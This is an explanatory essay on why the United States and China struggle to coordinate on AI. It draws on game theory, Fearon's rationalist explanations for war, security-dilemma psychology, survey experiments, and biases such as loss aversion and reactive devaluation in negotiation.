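# Psychological, corporate and cultural obstacles to international coordination on AI

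## What coordination requires and when failing to coordinate is irrational

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means that states or firms each adjust what they do with AI because they expect the others to do the same. The United States and China matter most because they account for most advanced AI. Both governments signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of human control. That same year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI development has continued rapidly despite these warnings.

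Some scholars attribute this gap between worry and conduct to errors of judgement, the incentives of companies and ministries, and national identity and culture. Others hold that governments refuse to cooperate because they want different things and have good reason to distrust each other. Choosing between these views requires some idea of what a clear-headed government would do in the same position, and so of what would count as a mistake.

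### What states and firms could agree on

In the least demanding kind of coordination, a company or government that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model, or an attack by AI agents, warns the others in time for them to act. Common safety testing is more demanding because the parties must agree on which tests a model should pass before release and who checks that it has. In a step toward this, ten countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes. The United States and China have already agreed that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons, and they held official talks on AI in Geneva before the talks of 2026. The most demanding proposals would limit the development of the most advanced AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence,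 meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports doing so.

American and Chinese documents on AI agree about its risks more than the countries' rivalry suggests. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material was an executive order that the Trump administration has since rescinded.

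Overlapping concerns are not enough for a deal, because states have much more to gain from cheating on some subjects than on others. A state gains very little by withholding a warning about a faulty model, but it might gain a lead that nobody can close by secretly breaking a limit on development. "Coordination on AI" therefore covers several strategic situations, and the two most important ones need quite different solutions.

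### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, the American research organisation. Trust does not solve the problem, because a government that knew its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

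In an assurance game, each side prefers joint restraint but will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Writers on AI also call this a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable outcomes, because neither side can gain by changing course alone. The two sides may end up in the worse outcome, joint racing, only because each expects the other to race.

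Scholars have long used both games to study arms races. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis used each to analyse the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and lead it to respond.

The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate. Each cell gives country A's payoff first and country B's second.

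| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, as A sees it, that B will restrain itself. If A holds back, it can expect 4*p*, since it gets nothing when B races. If A races, it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint pays when

4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* ≥ 2/3. That is the trust threshold: the lowest probability of the other side's restraint at which restraint is one's own best choice. At 60 percent confidence A should race, and if B reasons the same way they end up with 2 each when they could have had 4.

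Changing one payoff can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3, restraint requires 4*p* ≥ 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 2, which is impossible for a probability. Reassurance then can't help, but changing the payoffs could, for example through inspections backed by a penalty.

The threshold falls as joint racing becomes more dangerous. If joint racing is worth 1 instead of the 2 in the table, the threshold drops from two-thirds to one-half. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would bring such risks of great-power war, loss of control and concentrated power that joint restraint is vastly preferable, so the threshold is low and even very imperfect verification could be enough.

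That conclusion depends on how bad it is to be the only one who stops. In their example, a government expects a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build it if the government does not. The government considers the rival building it as disastrous as the catastrophe, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that the rival would too, and few governments have ever been that sure of an adversary.

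### Which game describes the AI race

The popular case for racing to build AI describes a prisoner's dilemma: if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out this reasoning and rejects it. Formal models support both sides, and they are useful for showing what the answer depends on.

The simplest model is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. Whoever builds AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates,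 the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *c*, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

Against a cautious rival, accelerating gains a country an extra (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but adds the shared cost *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, they are in an assurance game, a kind of coordination game in which joint caution is stable once reached. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so any shared cost above 2 makes it an assurance game. The trust threshold is the gain divided by the cost, so it is two-thirds again with a cost of 3 and one-tenth with a cost of 20. In either game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too.

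In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the two states differ in strength and reach a more varied result. Each state either pauses or races, and a winner who raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The outcome depends on how bad that loss would be relative to the value of a safe victory. If the loss is relatively small, both states race. If it is very large, each pauses whatever the other does. The assurance game, which they call the world of "Trust", falls between these two cases. A fourth outcome, in which the leader is willing to pause but the laggard sees an opportunity and races, can occur only if the states differ in strength.

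By their formulas, two equally strong states competing for a winner-takes-all prize are in an assurance game if losing control would be about 1.6 to 8.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. This range assumes that capability largely determines who gets there first. With more technological uncertainty, sprinting helps less, and the range falls to about 0.8 to 2.2. So a government that thinks losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good is in the racing zone under the first assumption and in the assurance game under the second.

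*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes the less hopeful payoffs. In its game, each country prefers mutual restraint to mutual advance, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the rival does. Both results follow from the payoffs the modellers chose, not from evidence about Washington or Beijing. The most important payoff is what a country gains by racing ahead of a rival that has stopped.

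Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and reason that a race for it must therefore be extremely dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would bring such an advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, even for an opponent with AGI. If he is right, getting there first is worth much less than the race's advocates suppose, which also moves the situation towards an assurance game, but for a different reason.

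That game applies only if both governments prefer joint restraint. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries assess the risks and rewards identically. If one would race regardless, the other has no reason to wait for a deal, however sincerely it wants one. Trust therefore concerns what the rival wants as well as what it will do next.

### Bounded rationality

The players in these games calculate perfectly, but officials have limited information, time and attention. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon built an account of choice around those limits in the 1950s. Bounded rationality is decision-making within those limits, which relies on shortcuts and so errs in predictable ways. Random errors would make some governments too trusting and others too suspicious, but a bias, which is a systematic error of judgement, can push many governments the same way.

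Simon's work was a forerunner of what political scientists call the behavioural revolution, the use of evidence about how people actually choose, much of it experimental, to revise models that assume perfect calculation. *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations*, a survey of this research by Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues, traces it chiefly to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They found that people misjudge probabilities in regular ways, and that people measure outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point and give more weight to losses.

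The survey sorts the findings into preferences, beliefs and decision-making, each of which affects the assurance game. Preferences set the payoffs. People who discount the near future steeply, for example, give too little weight to a rival's later retaliation, so "we will if you will" promises are less effective. Beliefs set *p*. Hafner-Burton and colleagues open with the Iraq War of 2003, before which the Clinton and Bush administrations had much the same information about Iraq but very different beliefs. Decision-making determines whether leaders consider an option at all, since busy leaders favour the familiar choice and avoid complicated departures from the status quo.

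Some of this evidence is encouraging for cooperation. In experiments, people share and trust more than the standard theory predicts. In repeated assurance games, the players who think furthest ahead cooperate more because they expect other players to respond to their cooperation.

Early research produced a long list of biases but gave little indication of when each would appear or how strongly. More recent work looks at differences between individuals, which is more realistic but makes prediction harder. Applying either to states also means moving from individual to collective decisions, a step Hafner-Burton and colleagues call the "aggregation issue". They point out that governments design institutions partly to catch individual errors. They also raise doubts about whether the experiments replicate and whether their results hold outside the laboratory. A bias found in volunteers is therefore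 only a reason to look for the same bias in a cabinet.

### How rational states can fail to agree

A ruinous outcome does not necessarily mean that somebody blundered. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is the best-known warning against that inference, and it begins with a puzzle. War is costly, so two states in a dispute should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, yet wars still happen.

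Suppose, for example, that two states contest something worth 100. The first would win a war with 60 percent probability, and each would lose 10 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second, so any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than a war would. Fearon argued that the lack of a world government to keep the peace does not solve the puzzle of why states fight, because it does not explain why these two cannot agree on, say, 60 for the first and 40 for the second.

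Fearon found two convincing answers that leave the states fully rational. One is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate or conceal them to get better terms, so the two may not be able to find the acceptable settlements just by talking. The other is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot make a promise credible because it would later benefit from breaking it. Fearon counted preventive war as a commitment problem because a rising power might gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong.

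Fearon allowed for a third explanation, indivisible goods, but thought it weaker than the other two. Some goods cannot be divided, such as a throne with two claimants. However, states can usually add side payments, link one issue to another or take turns. Where they can't, the cause tends to be domestic politics more than the good itself.

The same puzzle arises with AI, since racing is also costly and some agreement would often suit both sides better. The same explanations apply too. A government knows more than its rival about its own laboratories' progress, and it may have reasons to hide a lead or bluff about one. A promise not to build superintelligence creates a severe commitment problem if the side that breaks it would then be too strong to punish. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, another LessWrong essay, applies both of Fearon's main mechanisms and argues that commitment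 is the more dangerous. The benefits of superintelligence, and a say in how it is used, can be shared, even though first place in the race may look like an indivisible prize.

Inspection is the usual remedy for both problems, but it has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without exposing the state's defences. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical and run throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to see a great many secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence, arguing that a project to build it would need the very largest data centres and would stand out. They concede that the exception weakens if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computing power.

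Fearon recognized that governments are not always rational. His 1995 article names two other sources of war, leaders who misjudge the costs and leaders who enjoy the benefits while others bear the costs. He sets both aside, though he calls the second very important in practice. The article is useful here as a baseline because it shows how much failure can occur without bias or self-serving ministries.

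### When a failure counts as irrational

That baseline suggests that a failure to coordinate is behavioural or institutional only if a state with beliefs as accurate as the available evidence allowed would have judged cooperation to be in its own interest. If the standard instead required beliefs that were actually true, every government deceived by a competent rival would count as irrational, and the account would leave out the role Fearon gives to private information.

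In the illustrative game, the threshold is two-thirds. Suppose the evidence available to a government supports 80 percent confidence that its rival will restrain itself. If officials estimate 50 percent because they read every ambiguous move as hostile, and so choose to race, the failure is behavioural. If they estimate correctly but a ministry blocks the agreement to protect its budget, the failure is institutional. Several such obstacles can also combine to lower confidence and raise the threshold.

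If the evidence supports only 50 percent confidence that the rival will cooperate, racing is the correct choice. Both countries may end up with a payoff of 2 instead of 4, and it may emerge years later that the rival had been willing to cooperate all along. That would be unfortunate, but neither country need have made an error. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would not be a mistake even if a country were completely confident that its rival would cooperate.

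Payoffs are harder to judge than probabilities. A government that values a lead over a restrained rival at 5, when the evidence supports 3, has mistaken an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma, and by this standard its refusal to cooperate is a behavioural failure. But no one has yet built a superintelligence and used it against another state, so there is little evidence of what such a lead would be worth, and careful people interpret it differently. To show that officials overvalued the lead, we therefore need evidence of how they reached their view, such as whether they looked at estimates that contradicted it and whether they would have accepted equally weak evidence for the opposite conclusion.

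## How governments misread a rival's intentions

A government cannot observe a rival's intentions, so its estimate of *p*, the probability that the rival will restrain itself, depends on how officials interpret the rival's actions. Most of what states do with AI has both an innocent and a threatening explanation. For example, a new data centre might run models that design drugs or models that break into foreign networks, and it would look the same from the outside in either case.

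### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950, and scholars including Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser later analysed it in detail. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) describes how the steps a state takes to protect itself, such as building weapons, putting forces on alert and forming alliances, alarm other states. Those states respond in kind, hostility grows, and neither side ends up better off.

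*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses the term "security dilemma" for situations in which benign states come into conflict because of misplaced distrust. It defines a benign state as one with the preferences of a player in the assurance game, and a hostile state as one with the preferences of a player in the prisoner's dilemma. A benign state knows its own type but not its rival's, so it doesn't know which game it is playing.

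### How a defensive move comes to look like aggression

Suppose the United States bars the sale of advanced AI chips to China to keep the chips out of weapons. Chinese officials can see the ban but not the reason for it, and a government that wanted to keep China weak permanently might impose the same ban.

Officials can then commit the fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to explain other people's conduct too much by their character and too little by their circumstances. *The Damocles Delusion* (Pomeroy, 2025) gives the example of concluding that the Soviets had evil intentions while discounting their need for weapons to protect themselves. Chinese officials who make this error conclude that the ban reflects America's character, and they give little weight to American fears about China's army. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College,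 blames the error in part for the 2003 purge of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party, which made Iraq much harder to stabilise. American officials had assumed that senior members must be true believers.

Intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that people intended the effects of their actions, makes the inference worse. If an export rule cut off a Chinese hospital that its drafters had never heard of, a Chinese official with this bias would conclude that they meant to hurt the hospital. Kertzer and colleagues (2022) count it among the "hawkish biases", which they found to be as strong in groups as in individuals.

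China responds by subsidising its own chip makers and building more data centres. American officials could interpret this in more than one way, and they may make a mistake that intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, which is assuming that a rival sees the world as you do. They know the ban was defensive, so they assume Beijing knows it too. They therefore rule out fear as a reason for the new data centres, and ambition seems the obvious explanation.

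The term also has an older meaning. In 1961 the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian and had visited the Soviet Union, reported that the Soviet picture of America was "curiously similar" to the American picture of the Soviet Union. Each country saw itself as peaceful and the other as aggressive. Abbe sees the same pattern today, with Washington and Beijing each calling the other expansionist and escalatory.

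Some invented numbers show how much a misreading can matter. Suppose American officials are 80 percent confident that China would honour a joint limit on AI, and then learn of a new Chinese data centre. A China that planned to cheat would build it with 90 percent probability. A China that would honour the limit, but feared losing access to chips, would build it with 80 percent probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

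(0.80 × 0.80) / (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.78.

So their confidence should hardly change. But if they overlook China's fear, they might think an honest China would have only a 30 percent chance of building the data centre. The same formula then puts their confidence at 57 percent, which is below the two-thirds threshold in the earlier illustrative game, so they race. A second data centre would reduce their confidence to 31 percent, when the evidence supported 76 percent.

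American officials then tighten the chip ban, and Chinese officials take this as proof that they were right about America. By now each government can accurately list many unfriendly acts by the other.

### Evidence from surveys in China and the United States

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, tested whether ordinary people reason in this way. In 2016 they ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China, using conflict scenarios in the South China Sea and Hawaii. Respondents in both countries attributed their own country's actions to defensive motives and the other country's to offensive ones. These views contradict each other, so at least one public must be wrong about each country's motives, but the experiments don't show which.

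The pattern was especially strong among Chinese respondents, who viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions. This is surprising because older psychological research, which Abbe reviews, suggests that Americans readily explain behaviour by character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes. The gap may have narrowed since 2016, because American opinion of China has worsened. The share of Americans who considered China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024.

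Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, looked for ways to reduce this suspicion, with parallel surveys in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to ease the security dilemma:

- **Distinguishable weapons.** If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a peaceful state can arm without alarming anyone.
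- **Trade.** Economic interdependence makes conflict expensive for both sides.
- **Nuclear weapons.** A state that can retaliate has less reason to fear invasion.
- **The dilemma itself.** People who realise that the other side is also afraid might judge it less harshly.

None of these prompts easily reduced the perception of threat, and Bell and Quek conclude that the problem is relatively intractable. Their result casts more doubt on persuasion than on the remedies themselves, because reading about trade in a survey is a much weaker experience than depending on it for a living. But the first remedy is hardly available for AI, since the same chips and models serve both civilian and military purposes.

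Pomeroy argues that a sense of power makes people perceive more threats, although governments commonly assume that becoming stronger will make them feel safer. The proposed reason is that powerful people rely more on gut feeling and existing beliefs and pay less attention to others. In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All read that the neighbour had a 10 percent chance of eventually using it against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour and that an attack on its nuclear programme had a 90 percent chance of success. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10 percent chance of success. Participants who imagined leading the more powerful country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a scale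 from 0 to 10. The effect was larger among people who already believed that other countries had aggressive intentions towards China.

In May 2024 Pomeroy ran an extended version with 1,434 adults in the United States, adding a weak country whose attack would have a 5 percent chance of success. Leaders of the powerful country rated the neighbour's intentions 0.24 points more aggressive on a seven-point scale than leaders of the weak country did. They were also more confident in their judgement, by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and more supportive of attacking, by 1.21 points out of ten.

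The last of these results is poor evidence of bias, because there is much more reason to attack when the attack will probably succeed. Pomeroy's argument that gut feeling explains the results has the same problem, since one measure of gut feeling was agreement that risky military action now was better than possible losses later. Another of Pomeroy's experiments avoids this problem. In it, Americans put under time pressure while considering a future crisis over Taiwan were more likely than other participants to see China as a serious threat with aggressive intentions.

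Pomeroy also reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, legislators and military officers. Those who thought Russia's power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. Pomeroy controlled for membership of the ruling party, but respondents who trust Russian state media might have picked up both beliefs from it. An earlier experiment by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found instead that people on the stronger side perceived less military threat. If Pomeroy is right and the finding applies to AI, a growing American lead would not reassure Washington about China, though the effect on perceived threat would probably be small.

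Most participants in these three studies were members of the public, and the researchers asked them about military disputes and nuclear weapons, not AI. Their answers show that people in both countries are prone to this kind of suspicion and that a short prompt does little to remove it. We can't infer from their answers how often officials with intelligence reports and weeks to read them make the same mistake, or how large the mistake would be for a technology whose military value is still disputed.

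Officials may also disagree with one another more than their public statements suggest. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign-policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. They found noticeably varied views on China, although many participants complained of groupthink or "hawkflation". Lin and Ralston (2026) also question the conventional belief that the United States has reached a consensus on China in *The Elusive Consensus*.

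### Why imagining the rival's view can backfire

Herz thought that governments might calm a conflict by recognising that the rival could be acting out of fear, as Baker (2019) recounts in *The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation*. Many later writers have advised leaders to consider the rival's perspective. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this advice by asking some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before choosing a response. Americans who did so became more willing to reciprocate a de-escalation. Chinese respondents who did so became more inclined to escalate, because they interpreted the American de-escalation as weakness.

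One reason is that people who try to imagine a rival's thoughts have to rely on what they already believe about the rival. In another experiment that Abbe describes, American adults said they wanted less military activity in the South China Sea but generally assumed that Chinese citizens wanted to escalate. Participants who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that Chinese people shared their preferences, while those who felt different relied more on a stereotype of Chinese people as competitive and eager to dominate. Asking this second group to think harder about China's point of view may simply give them a more detailed picture of an enemy.

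Competition has a similar effect even without a foreign rival. Students in China's Zhejiang province played a game in which they could send money to a partner. Taking the partner's perspective led them to send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive, because they expected an opponent to be selfish.

People are also bad at guessing what others find threatening. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) ran an experiment with 839 Americans on two issues that some people find frightening, climate change and illegal immigration. Half of them rated how far one of these issues threatened them in nine ways, such as physical harm or financial loss. The other half tried to guess what worried people would say. The guessers beat chance only if they thought the issue as dangerous as the worried people did. Those who saw little danger were right less often than chance,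 although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not significantly help. An American official who sees nothing threatening in a chip ban is in much the same position as the guessers who saw little danger, and Beijing may also be trying to deceive that official.

Still, trying to see a dispute from the other side's perspective sometimes helps. In a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs in which both people were good at taking the other's perspective reached more peaceful outcomes and larger joint gains. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked Americans whether the United States should ratify a treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation, after inviting some of them to consider how China's or India's leader would see it. This modestly increased support, and the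 published article, which covers 6,292 respondents, reports that the whole effect came from people with weak party loyalties. Perspective-taking may work better for treaties than for military confrontations because a proposed treaty makes people think of shared interests rather than danger. But the evidence on military disputes is mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses survey data from China and the United States, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation.

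Abbe recommends that officials seek out information about the rival's view and test their assumptions against it, since imagination alone is unreliable. Until 2020 the US Army taught a simple exercise for this purpose, in which officers wrote down how they saw themselves and the opponent, and how they thought the opponent saw them and itself. Before the chip ban, the exercise would at least have made American officials write down how China might explain the ban.

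### Telling fear from ambition

Suspicion of a rival is sometimes correct. British and French leaders made the opposite mistake to the one in the chip-ban example when they accepted Hitler's assurances at Munich in 1938. Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* warns of a spiral between the two countries, but it also expresses doubt that either government's intentions are really defensive. If those intentions aren't defensive, reassurance could be dangerous.

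In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state by strengthening one's military and showing resolve. The same measures can provoke an insecure state into the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Whether China is greedy or insecure about AI depends on what its leaders want from the technology, and a survey of the public cannot establish that.

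Uncertainty about a rival's intentions does not by itself justify assuming the worst, though scholars known as offensive realists hold that governments have to do so because they can almost never be confident about those intentions. If an insecure state is more likely than a greedy one to take a certain action, seeing a rival take it should raise a government's trust at least a little.

Sound inference therefore requires comparing how likely a greedy rival was to act this way with how likely a frightened one was. The American officials in the numerical example went wrong because they underestimated how often a frightened China would build data centres. A later reader of their memos could check whether they had considered fear and had said in advance what evidence would change their minds. If they treated a new data centre as proof of ambition and a cancelled one as proof of concealment, nothing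 China did could have counted in its favour.

A rival's conduct over time reveals more about its intentions than any single act. If China sped up its AI development after each new chip restriction and slowed down when the United States relaxed one, fear would be a good explanation. If it kept the same pace whatever Washington did, ambition or ordinary commercial demand would be more likely.

Governments can also reveal their intentions by taking a risk that a hostile state would refuse. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this as a two-round game, which Yoder and Haynes describe and test. In their version, a benign state gets a payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Either type gets −1 if the other side exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. The probability that the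 other state is benign is *t*, and α is the importance of the first round relative to the second.

A hostile state that pretends to be benign gives up α in the first round. In return, it can expect to gain 2*t* by exploiting a trusting partner in the second. It will not bother to pretend if α is at least 2*t*. A benign state that cooperates in the first round takes an expected loss of α(1 − 2*t*) compared with defecting, and can expect to gain 2*t* from cooperation in the second. So when *t* is below one-half, first-round cooperation identifies a benign state if

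2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

Some value of α always satisfies this condition, however low the trust. If *t* is 25 percent, the first round has to be between 50 and 100 percent as important as the second. If *t* is 10 percent, it has to be between 20 and 25 percent as important. For AI, the first round might be opening one large data centre to foreign inspectors. The data centre would have to be valuable enough that a government planning to cheat would keep it closed, but not so valuable that an honest government would be afraid to open it.

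Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players identified each other best when the first round was of intermediate importance. But even the most credible signals left players with considerable doubt, and pairs of benign players often failed to cooperate. Players who initially distrusted each other also found it significantly harder to cooperate, and this effect was larger than in the model.

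## How negotiators undervalue concessions and misjudge shared risks

Even negotiators who trust a rival must weigh what they would give up against what they would receive, and judge how much danger an agreement would remove. People make predictable errors in all these judgments, and some scholars think most of these errors work against compromise.

### Do most biases favour hawks?

In 2007 Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed biases from 40 years of psychological research and were surprised that every one favoured hawks. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) develops the argument, defining "hawkish" as inclined towards suspicion, hostility and aggression in a conflict, and less inclined to trust and cooperate when the two sides discuss a settlement. Kahneman and Renshon imagine a leader with two advisers, a hawk and a dove, and argue that biases will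 make the hawk more persuasive than the hawk's arguments deserve.

Two of the seven biases are the fundamental attribution error and the illusion of transparency, which is people's tendency to overestimate how obvious their motives are. During the Korean War, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, thought China could not possibly doubt that the UN forces advancing towards its border meant it no harm, but China sent almost 800,000 troops against them.

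The journalist Matthew Continetti replied that doves show these biases just as often. Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* summarises his point that doves take a rival's docility at face value, just as hawks take a rival's hostility. Continetti also complained, in a passage quoted on the blog Chicago Boyz, that the 2007 article examined only four biases closely and mentioned only three experiments. The 2009 chapter has far more evidence, but his point about doves still has some merit.

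Between adversaries, the attribution error mostly encourages distrust. People tend to explain an enemy's bad behaviour by its character and its good behaviour by its circumstances, a pattern Daniel Heradstveit found in interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. Optimism is less consistent in its effect, since leaders can also be too hopeful about a negotiated settlement, as Kahneman and Renshon concede. Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, makes leaders want to keep what their country already has, so it could make them reluctant to start a war. In talks on AI, however, each country already has the freedom to build what it likes, and loss aversion favours keeping that freedom.

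Kahneman and Renshon call the pattern a chance observation and say they have found no deep reason for it. Most of the experiments they cite were not about international conflict.

### Why an even trade can feel unfair

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky set out their findings on gains and losses as prospect theory, in which the reference point is usually what people have now. In 1992 they estimated the strength of loss aversion from the choices that 25 graduate students made between gambles for money. For the median student, a gain of size *x* had a value of

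*x*^0.88,

and a loss of the same size had a value of

−2.25 × *x*^0.88.

The exponent is slightly below 1, so each extra unit matters a little less than the one before. The 2.25 is the weight on losses relative to gains. These estimates fit the common finding that most people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. Winning $200 is worth only about 1.84 times as much as winning $100, which is not enough to offset a $100 loss weighted at 2.25.

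Suppose two countries each give up 10 units of something they both want, and each receives 10 in return. The gain feels like 10^0.88, or about 7.6, and the loss feels like −2.25 × 7.6, or about −17.1. An even trade therefore seems to both of them like a bad deal. To feel compensated, a country would have to receive an amount *g* such that

*g*^0.88 = 2.25 × 10^0.88,

which gives *g* ≈ 25. They can't both receive 25 when each gives up 10, so they reject the trade. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon applied the same ratio to arms control: if two countries each cut 100 missiles, neither will think the bargain fair.

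Countries usually trade different things, which makes agreement easier, but loss aversion can still prevent it. Suppose the United States offers to limit the computing power its companies use to train AI models, and China offers to let inspectors into its data centres. Each country would lose 10 from its own concession and gain 20 from the other's, so both would come out 10 ahead. But a gain of 20 feels like only 14.0, while a loss of 10 feels like 17.1, so they both refuse. With these estimates, loss aversion blocks any deal in which a country gets back less than about two and a half times what it gives up.

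A government that hates losses seems to be making a mistake, and not simply acting on different preferences, because those preferences change with what it already has. In a classroom experiment, Kahneman and two colleagues gave half the participants a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. The others could choose between a mug and a sum of money. The owners valued the mug at $7.12 on average and the others at $3.50, although everyone could go home with either a mug or cash. By the same logic, a government that rejected the trade of compute limits for inspections might fight to keep it if that trade were already in force.

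Loss aversion is weaker for things that people hold in order to trade. Kahneman and Renshon therefore expect a country to show little of it over territory seized as a bargaining chip, and they note that experienced traders of sports memorabilia show less of it. American officials would find their restrictions on chip exports easier to give up if they saw them as something to bargain with rather than as a permanent protection.

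Whether a concession feels like a loss also depends on the reference point. Limiting unbuilt data centres may feel like forgoing a gain, while closing existing ones would feel like a loss. This suggests that limits are easier to agree on early, unless officials already think of the planned data centres as theirs. People also seem to get used to gains faster than to losses. After a few years of chip restrictions, Washington might consider them normal while Beijing still compared its position with the free access it once had. A partial relaxation would then feel like a loss to both.

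Fear of betrayal makes concessions harder still, because people anticipate how much they would regret having trusted a cheat. In the illustrative assurance game, a country that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0. If the prospect of regret lowers this to −2, restraint pays only when

4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

and the trust threshold rises from two-thirds to 80 percent.

Negotiators may also reason about a possible war as if it were certain. Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage, and asked people to choose in advance between a sure $30 in that stage and an 80 percent chance of $45. Of those asked, 74 percent chose the $30. But when the game had a single stage with the same overall odds, a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, 58 percent chose the $45. In the two-stage version, people had treated the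 $30 as certain although they would probably never reach the second stage, which Kahneman and Renshon call pseudo-certainty.

They see the same mistake in the Israeli debate over returning the Sinai peninsula to Egypt. Opponents stressed how valuable the Sinai would be in a war, but overlooked that returning it might make war less likely. Israel agreed to return it in 1978, and the two countries have been at peace since. An American official who opposes any limit on AI because the United States would need the best AI in a war with China may be making the same mistake.

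The figure of 25 for 10 is an illustration, not a prediction of what a government would demand. Kahneman and Renshon say it would be unreasonable to expect a theory of choices between gambles to predict how national leaders will negotiate.

### How a proposal loses value because of its author

Reactive devaluation means valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it. In the 1980s the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger, with colleagues, asked American pedestrians about the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's proposal for deep cuts in both countries' nuclear weapons. Of those told the plan came from President Reagan, 90 percent thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed. The share was 80 percent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent among those told it came from Gorbachev.

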